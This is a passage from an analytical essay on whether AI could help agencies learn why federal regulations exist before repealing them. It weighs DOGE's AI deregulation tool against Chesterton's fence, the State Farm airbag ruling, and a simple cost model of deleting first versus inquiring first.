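4. It reads the statute, the committee reports and any court rulings, to see whether Congress or a judge required the exemption.
5. It searches later regulations, state laws and industry standards for references to the paragraph, which might reveal uses that developed afterwards.

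The AI would then write a short history of the rule, with a quotation and a page number for every claim, so that an official could check it quickly. It would also have to report when it found no reason for the rule.

That last requirement may be the hardest. It is easy to think of a sensible reason for almost any rule, and a language model can do it fluently. An invented purpose is also harder to catch than a misread statute because a reviewer can't refute it by checking the statute's text, though the quotations help if the reviewer reads them.

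Even a better model would sometimes fail, because comments on older rules may exist only on paper and some reasons were never written down. In San Francisco, city attorneys often had to track down knowledge that, according to Ho and colleagues, "existed nowhere in the written code". Staff identified some reports that looked obsolete but still helped with oversight, and others that nobody had filed in years. The Planning Department had skipped about half of its recurring reports without receiving a complaint. One report it did file overstated evictions by 1,600, or about 40%, and nobody seems to have noticed. These facts showed whether a report still served its purpose, and searching the code would not have revealed them.

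Uses that a rule's drafters never foresaw are even harder to identify. The fifth step finds them only where someone has cited the rule in a public document. If a charity uses a yearly report to decide where to send its volunteers but no public document mentions this, the AI cannot find the use, and the agency will learn of it only if the charity objects to the repeal.

### Better decisions or better justifications?

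Even a complete set of documents is informative only to the extent that the agency was honest in writing them. In August 2026 two scholars debated whether AI would improve agencies' decisions or only the reasons they publish. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, had argued that government bureaucracy will survive powerful AI and may grow with it. In his view, AI could help agencies perceive, reason, decide and remember, and could make their work easier for outsiders to examine.

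The economist James Broughel, who studies regulation, replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that this assumes agencies publish the reasoning they actually used. He thinks officials mostly settle decisions outside the public procedure, which he considers largely a formality. If their incentives stay the same, AI will help them write more persuasive justifications for decisions they would have made anyway.

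Broughel also expects AI to weaken public comments. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so an agency could treat its quality as a sign that the sender had something at stake and probably something to say. Now anyone can produce one with little effort, and agencies may start to discount them all. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality were fabricated. Yet Broughel acknowledges that the process sometimes works. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules.

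In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Congress, courts and the public could use AI too, and closer scrutiny might itself create those incentives.

Broughel has the stronger case about the agencies. DOGE's software was designed to draft the preamble for a repeal after staff had chosen what to delete, which is very close to what Broughel fears. A future AI that looked for the purpose of that repeal would find a fluent explanation written after the decision. Caputo's outside readers could catch some of these explanations, such as a preamble that contradicts the evidence in the agency's files, but they would have much more trouble with one that fits the evidence and leaves out the real motive.

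Incentives can also keep a rule in place when everybody knows that its purpose has gone. The Federal Reserve must report to Congress every year on the Presidential $1 Coin Program, although the government stopped minting the coins for circulation in 2011. *A Mandatory $1 Coin Report?* (Ho, 2026) describes how the Fed asks Congress each year to end the requirement, without success. An AI could trace the report's purpose in seconds, but the requirement would remain until Congress acted.

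Philip K. Howard, a lawyer who chairs the reform group Common Good, thinks that tidying the existing rules is the wrong goal. In *Can AI help us to humanize government?*, Howard (2026) accepts that AI can find duplication and contradictions, but says the deeper fault is the belief that detailed law can replace human judgment. He thinks AI should instead guide reformers towards simpler codes that leave more to responsible officials. Police could then use AI to spot trends, and teachers could use it to find gaps in what pupils have learned. He opposes using AI to apply today's rules automatically. In *When AI meets the red-tape state*, Howard (2026) predicts that this would cause a revolution, because there are too many rules, and they are too rigid, for anyone to obey in full.

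Howard's plan would suit a rule like the grain-elevator log. A short duty to control dust would keep the rule's purpose and let an inspector judge the method. The plan would work badly for rules meant to limit an official's discretion, because handing the decision back to the official removes the protection entirely. Howard once found that disciplining a pupil in New York City could involve 66 legal steps and considerations, and he would rather let teachers and administrators use their judgment. But some of those steps presumably exist to protect children from teachers with poor judgment, and a reformer would need to know which ones before starting to simplify.

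## How is the fence argument used for and against AI-driven deregulation?

Few people have explicitly cited Chesterton's fence against AI-driven deregulation, and no published argument seems to cite it against DOGE's AI tool. Critics have used the parable to oppose DOGE's firings and spending freezes, while some supporters of deregulation have used it to defend repeals. The same reasoning appears more often without the name, including in think-tank writers' advice to DOGE and in a 1983 Supreme Court decision on how agencies may repeal their rules.

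### Who makes the argument

Puri uses the fence against the Trump administration's cuts in general. Puri complains that the team under Elon Musk, the businessman who led DOGE in early 2025, fired workers without checking whether they looked after nuclear warheads or fought bird flu. *The case for conservatism*, a Vox column from the first months of Trump's second term, uses the parable to argue against a freeze on domestic spending, a pause in foreign aid and the drive to push out federal workers. Both pieces appeared before the news that DOGE hoped to delete 100,000 regulations.

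*Chesterton's Fence is no more* (2025) applies the fence argument to AI, but in software rather than regulation. In it, a programmer describes leaving unfamiliar code alone on the assumption that a sensible colleague wrote it for a reason, and argues that AI-generated code undermines that assumption. The same could happen in law if agencies draft rules with AI, as the Transportation Department planned to. A clause might be there only because such clauses are common in the model's training data, and a later reformer would find no purpose behind it. But people wrote nearly all the rules that DOGE's tool was meant to review, so Chesterton's presumption that someone had a reason for a rule still applies to them.

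Will Rinehart makes the fence argument without mentioning Chesterton in *DOGE Needs to Dig Deeper Than Its Leaders Understand* (2024), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart wants to use AI to turn regulations into code so that people can see what the rules cost households and businesses, but warns DOGE's leaders that "You can't reform what you don't fully comprehend" and urges them to map how agencies work before changing anything.

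Rinehart also shows that a deregulator can pass Chesterton's test. When a San Francisco restaurant called Flying Falafel tried to open a second branch, a neighbouring gyro shop used the city's review process to block it. Rinehart looked up the purpose of that process, which was to check that a proposal suited the neighbourhood and to let local groups raise concerns. He concludes that provisions like this give too many people a veto and should be removed. Research can also show that no repeal is needed. Rinehart quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, on the many meetings in which officials called an improvement to a public service illegal. Weeks of research sometimes revealed that the obstacle was a 25-year-old memo that people had read too strictly.

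*Operation Brushfire*, another plan written for DOGE, came closer to following Chesterton's principle than the tool DOGE built. In this brief for the Club for Growth Foundation, Jason Killmeyer proposes giving a language model the regulations, their yearly revisions, the history of congressional hearings and every Supreme Court ruling. The model would have to justify each proposed deletion in writing, so the burden of proof would fall on removing a rule. But Killmeyer also suggests a later "Slasher AI" that would shrink the regulations to a chosen percentage of their current length, a target unrelated to what the rules are for.

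The best reply that accepts Chesterton's principle predates DOGE. In a 2022 article for Econlib, an economics website, Kevin Corcoran argues that critics of economic regulation have already worked out why the regulations exist, as Chesterton asked. Using public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, they conclude that lobbyists obtained most regulations to protect themselves at the public's expense. Corcoran also cites the economist Ronald Coase, whose journal published many studies of particular regulations. Almost all of them found that the regulations had bad results.

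This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the fence as a defence of regulation in general. But a theory about most rules doesn't identify the exceptions, and Corcoran mentions a large group of them, environmental protections, which Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution concluded have probably done more good than harm. DOGE's tool also didn't apply the theory. None of its nine criteria covers whether a lobby was behind a rule, and its listed inputs didn't include the public comments that might have shown this.

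In The Advocates of Self-Government's *Chesterton's Vampire Stakes*, Max Borders accepts Chesterton's fence as a good rule of thumb but thinks that the sicker a system is, the more drastic its reform should be. He wants Congress to make DOGE permanent. But judging how sick a system is requires knowing what its parts do.

### The fence in court

US courts already enforce something like Chesterton's fence. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, they strike down agency actions that lack a reasoned explanation. The leading case on repeals concerned car safety.

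In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", which protect people who don't buckle up. A manufacturer could install either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. In 1980 the department's safety agency estimated that the restraints would save 9,000 more lives a year once every car had them. The next year, under President Reagan and with the car industry in trouble, the agency rescinded the requirement before it took effect. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts for about 99%, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency concluded that the rule might achieve little for its cost of about $1 billion. Insurance companies sued.

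Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) sent the matter back to the agency. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone, an option it hadn't discussed at all. Five of them also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. People have to buckle an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic one keeps working until somebody detaches it, so those who did nothing would still be protected.

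White reasoned that a settled rule reflects an agency's informed judgment, so the law presumes against "changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record". An agency may repeal a rule because it seriously doubts that the rule works, but it must explain that doubt and generally also explain why it didn't look for more evidence first.

That last requirement is close to Chesterton's "Go away and think", but the agency would have passed the popular version of his test, because it knew exactly what its rule was for. It lost because it had evidence against only one of the two ways of complying and scrapped both. White also refused to consider reasons that lawyers thought of after the repeal, so an agency can't repeal a rule first and research its purpose after being sued.

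This makes AI errors a problem even for people who want the repeals to succeed. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out that a judge who finds an AI-generated mistake in an opinion can withdraw and correct it, but an agency is usually stuck with the reasoning it published. A court could strike down a whole repeal over a small mistake.

James Burnham, who was DOGE's general counsel for six months, argues in *State Farm and Making Deregulation Make Sense* that repealing a regulation should require less justification than enacting one. Burnham says that a regulation restricts what people may do, while a repeal gives them back their freedom, so the government shouldn't need an elaborate process for repeal. Burnham also argues that the Supreme Court applied a searching test in *State Farm* only because the car-safety statute expressly covers orders "revoking" a standard.

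White did rely on that wording, but he also wrote that nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act treats a repeal like a decision not to regulate, and his point about settled rules applies to any agency. Burnham acknowledges that lower courts have long applied the decision to all repeals. He prefers the partial dissent by Justice Rehnquist, who thought a new administration could weigh costs and benefits according to its own philosophy. Yet Rehnquist joined the ruling on airbags because the agency "gave no explanation at all", so even under Burnham's preferred standard, an agency would have to give some reason.

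The argument from freedom works best for rules that burden only the people they protect, but many rules restrict one group to protect another. Repealing the passive-restraint rule freed carmakers but left passengers with less protection. Burnham also notes that AI has probably reduced the staff needed to write repeals that survive in court. If so, the case for a lower standard is weaker, because giving reasons now takes less work.

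Burnham's boldest suggestion is that the president order a repeal and the agency cite the order as its reason, since the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't bind the president. President Trump has already done this with rules on the water pressure of shower heads. If courts accept such an order as a reason, an agency could repeal a rule without anyone explaining what it was for.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi responds to the case for easier repeal in an article co-written for *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. The article judges repealing a rule the same way as making one, by whether the benefits exceed the costs. DOGE's guidance counted compliance costs, displaced investment, lost sales and federal spending, but never mentioned benefits. The article calls the analysis before a repeal "good sludge" because, although "sludge" means paperwork and delay that stop people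 from getting things done, this analysis leads to better regulation.

The article's main example shows that analysis can favour repeal. Under Reagan, the workplace safety agency reconsidered a limit on cotton dust in textile mills, and Viscusi estimated the benefits of the alternatives. On those figures, relaxing the limit was clearly worthwhile. But the more advanced firms had already paid to comply and opposed any change, and the effort stopped. Those firms had acquired a stake in the rule unrelated to workers' health. A fence inquiry would uncover that stake, but officials would still have to decide whether it deserved protection.

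### Can a mistaken deletion be reversed?

Musk argued for deleting regulations first because mistakes could be reversed. The Washington Times (2025) reported in February that he thought regulations should be "default gone" and that, if one turned out to matter, "we [can] always add it back in". He compared America to Gulliver, tied down by millions of little strings. The comparison has merit because a reviewer who considers regulations one at a time may never find one worth cutting.

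Putting a rule back takes longer than Musk's remark suggests. Based on limited information, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2009 that rulemaking took about four years on average across 16 case studies. A separate Cato Institute article gives a median of 401 days from the first notice to the final rule, and about two and a half years for significant rules from the EPA's air office. An agency can act much faster if it has good cause to skip public comment. In a 2026 report, the GAO found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed. But agencies typically use this exception in an urgent crisis, so the harm from removing a rule may have to become obvious before they can use it.

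The passive-restraint rule took longer still. The 1977 schedule required all new cars to comply by model year 1984. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, from a later stage of the litigation, the Transportation Department issued essentially the same rule again in July 1984, after the Court's June 1983 decision. The new rule applied to 10% of the cars each company built after September 1, 1986, and to all of them only after September 1, 1989. The repeal and its reversal therefore delayed full compliance by about six years.

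The department chose some of that delay, but much of it had practical causes. In October 1982, while the case was still in the courts, the safety agency reported that carmakers probably couldn't comply before September 1985. Companies may need years to resume making what a repealed rule required, even if the agency can restore the rule's text in a day.

Some harms are permanent. Puri observes that the government can rehire a fired worker more easily than it can rebuild due process of law. The government can add interest to a late payment, but nobody can compensate a person who died in a crash. Musk's argument is therefore strongest for rules about money and paperwork and weakest for rules about safety. An agency has to know a rule's purpose to tell which kind it is.

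### Deleting first and inquiring first

A simple calculation shows when a rule is worth investigating before it is deleted. Let p be the chance that the rule is useful, H its yearly benefit if it is, and K its yearly cost. Restoring a deleted rule takes r years. An inquiry costs c and lasts t years. The calculation assumes that the inquiry correctly determines whether the rule is useful and that people notice a mistaken deletion at once.

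Deleting first goes wrong only if the rule is useful, in which case the public loses H − K a year until the rule returns. Inquiring first always costs c, and if the rule is useless, the public also bears its cost K during the inquiry. So inquiring first is better when

p(H − K)r > c + (1 − p)Kt

Suppose a rule has H = $50 million, K = $10 million, r = 3 and only a 2% chance of being useful. Deleting it first has an expected loss of 0.02 × $40 million × 3, or $2.4 million. If an inquiry takes half a year and costs $0.5 million, inquiring first has an expected loss of $0.5 million plus 0.98 × $10 million × 0.5, or $5.4 million, so Musk's approach is better. If AI cuts both the cost and the length of the inquiry tenfold, the expected loss from inquiring first falls to $0.54 million, and inquiring first becomes the better choice. An inquiry would then be worthwhile even if the rule had only a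 0.5% chance of being useful, compared with about 4.4% before.

The table changes one thing at a time. All the figures are invented except the yearly cost of $33 million, which comes from a DOGE estimate.

| Case | Loss from deleting first | Loss from inquiring first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow inquiry | $2.4m | $5.4m | Delete |
| Slow inquiry, but nobody notices the mistake for four years | $5.6m | $5.4m | Inquire |
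| Slow inquiry that fits inside the time a repeal takes anyway | $2.4m | $0.5m | Inquire |
| AI inquiry | $2.4m | $0.54m | Inquire |
| AI inquiry, and AI also makes restoration ten times faster | $0.24m | $0.54m | Delete |
| AI inquiry, rule with a hundredth of the costs and benefits | $0.024m | $0.055m | Delete |
| AI inquiry, yearly cost of $33m instead of $10m | $1.0m | $1.7m | Delete |
| AI inquiry that wrongly saves one useless rule in 50 for ten years | $2.4m | $2.5m | Delete |

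The third row may matter most in practice. A repeal through notice and comment usually takes months, so staff could investigate the rule's purpose during that time without adding delay. In this example, the inquiry would then be worth doing even without AI. An agency that skips public comment would not have this waiting period.

AI strengthens the case for investigating a rule before removing it only if it speeds up the investigation more than it speeds up restoring the rule. That seems likely for rules that require equipment, since AI can draft a rule quickly but can't refit a factory. Musk's little strings correspond to the sixth row. If a rule is small enough, even an easy investigation takes more effort than it saves.

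DOGE claimed that its deregulation drive could produce benefits of $3.3 trillion a year, or $33 million for each of 100,000 deleted regulations. If each deletion is worth that much, deleting first is better than waiting for even a fast inquiry. But a commentary from the Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, calls the estimate's logic apparently flawed.

The last row no longer assumes that the inquiry finds the truth. If AI invents a good purpose for just 2% of useless rules, and each of those rules survives ten more years, inquiry loses its advantage. Broughel's worry that AI will produce better justifications instead of better decisions therefore applies to keeping rules as well as repealing them.

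### Rules without authority

The calculation doesn't apply to a rule that the agency had no power to make. Supporters of deregulation can rightly reply that such a rule must go whatever its purpose, because a good purpose doesn't give an agency powers that Congress withheld.

However, only three of the tool's nine criteria directly concern an agency's authority. Two others deal at least partly with whether a rule is lawful, and the remaining four are about policy or drafting. One of those four targets regulations that merely repeat their statute and so don't exceed it. Jacobin highlighted racial classifications, costs to private enterprise and limits on innovation, and an agency can have full authority for a rule that meets any of these criteria.

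DOGE's instructions to reviewers, in documents from HUD (2026), also set a lower standard than illegality. The goal was to eliminate provisions that "may represent potential overreach" or impose unnecessary burdens. A provision that meets this standard may still be lawful, and if it is, the argument from authority can't justify deleting it.

Even when a rule is unlawful, its purpose affects what should happen next. If HUD discovered that it never had the power to require yearly smoke-alarm checks in public housing, it would have to stop requiring them. But Congress would need to know what the checks prevented in order to decide whether to require them itself.

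### Deregulation as constitutional repair

Senator Eric Schmitt takes the argument from authority further in *Foreword—The Post-Chevron Working Group Report in Action*. He calls the administration's repeals "constitutional repair" because, in his view, agencies have become an unelected fourth branch of government that the Constitution never created. He praises DOGE's AI tool for speeding up the repeals and denies that they were "scattershot", the word Howard later applied to DOGE's use of AI to cut programmes.

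Schmitt never mentions Chesterton, but the foreword can be read as a fence argument in which the fence is the separation of powers. Its builders wanted elected legislators to make the law, through a process difficult enough to prevent constant change, so that people could plan their lives. Later generations found the process inconvenient and let agencies bypass it. Schmitt can say what the old fence was for, as Chesterton asks.

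But letting agencies make rules was also a deliberate choice, so a reformer has to explain that fence too. White explains why Congress made that choice for cars. When it passed the safety statute in 1966, much of the technology was undeveloped or untested, and somebody with expertise had to study what worked, what it cost and what the public would accept. Schmitt partly answers this by proposing that Congress write more detailed statutes and hire the experts it needs to do so, which would serve the same purpose as delegation. Congress would need those experts before it could replace the rules that agencies delete.

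The old fence's purpose also counts against DOGE's method. Schmitt quotes *The Federalist*, the essays written in support of the Constitution, which warns against laws that change so often that nobody can guess what they will be tomorrow. Deleting half of all federal regulations within a year would be that kind of change, and the next president could reverse it. Schmitt recognises this danger and wants Congress to make the reforms permanent by statute.
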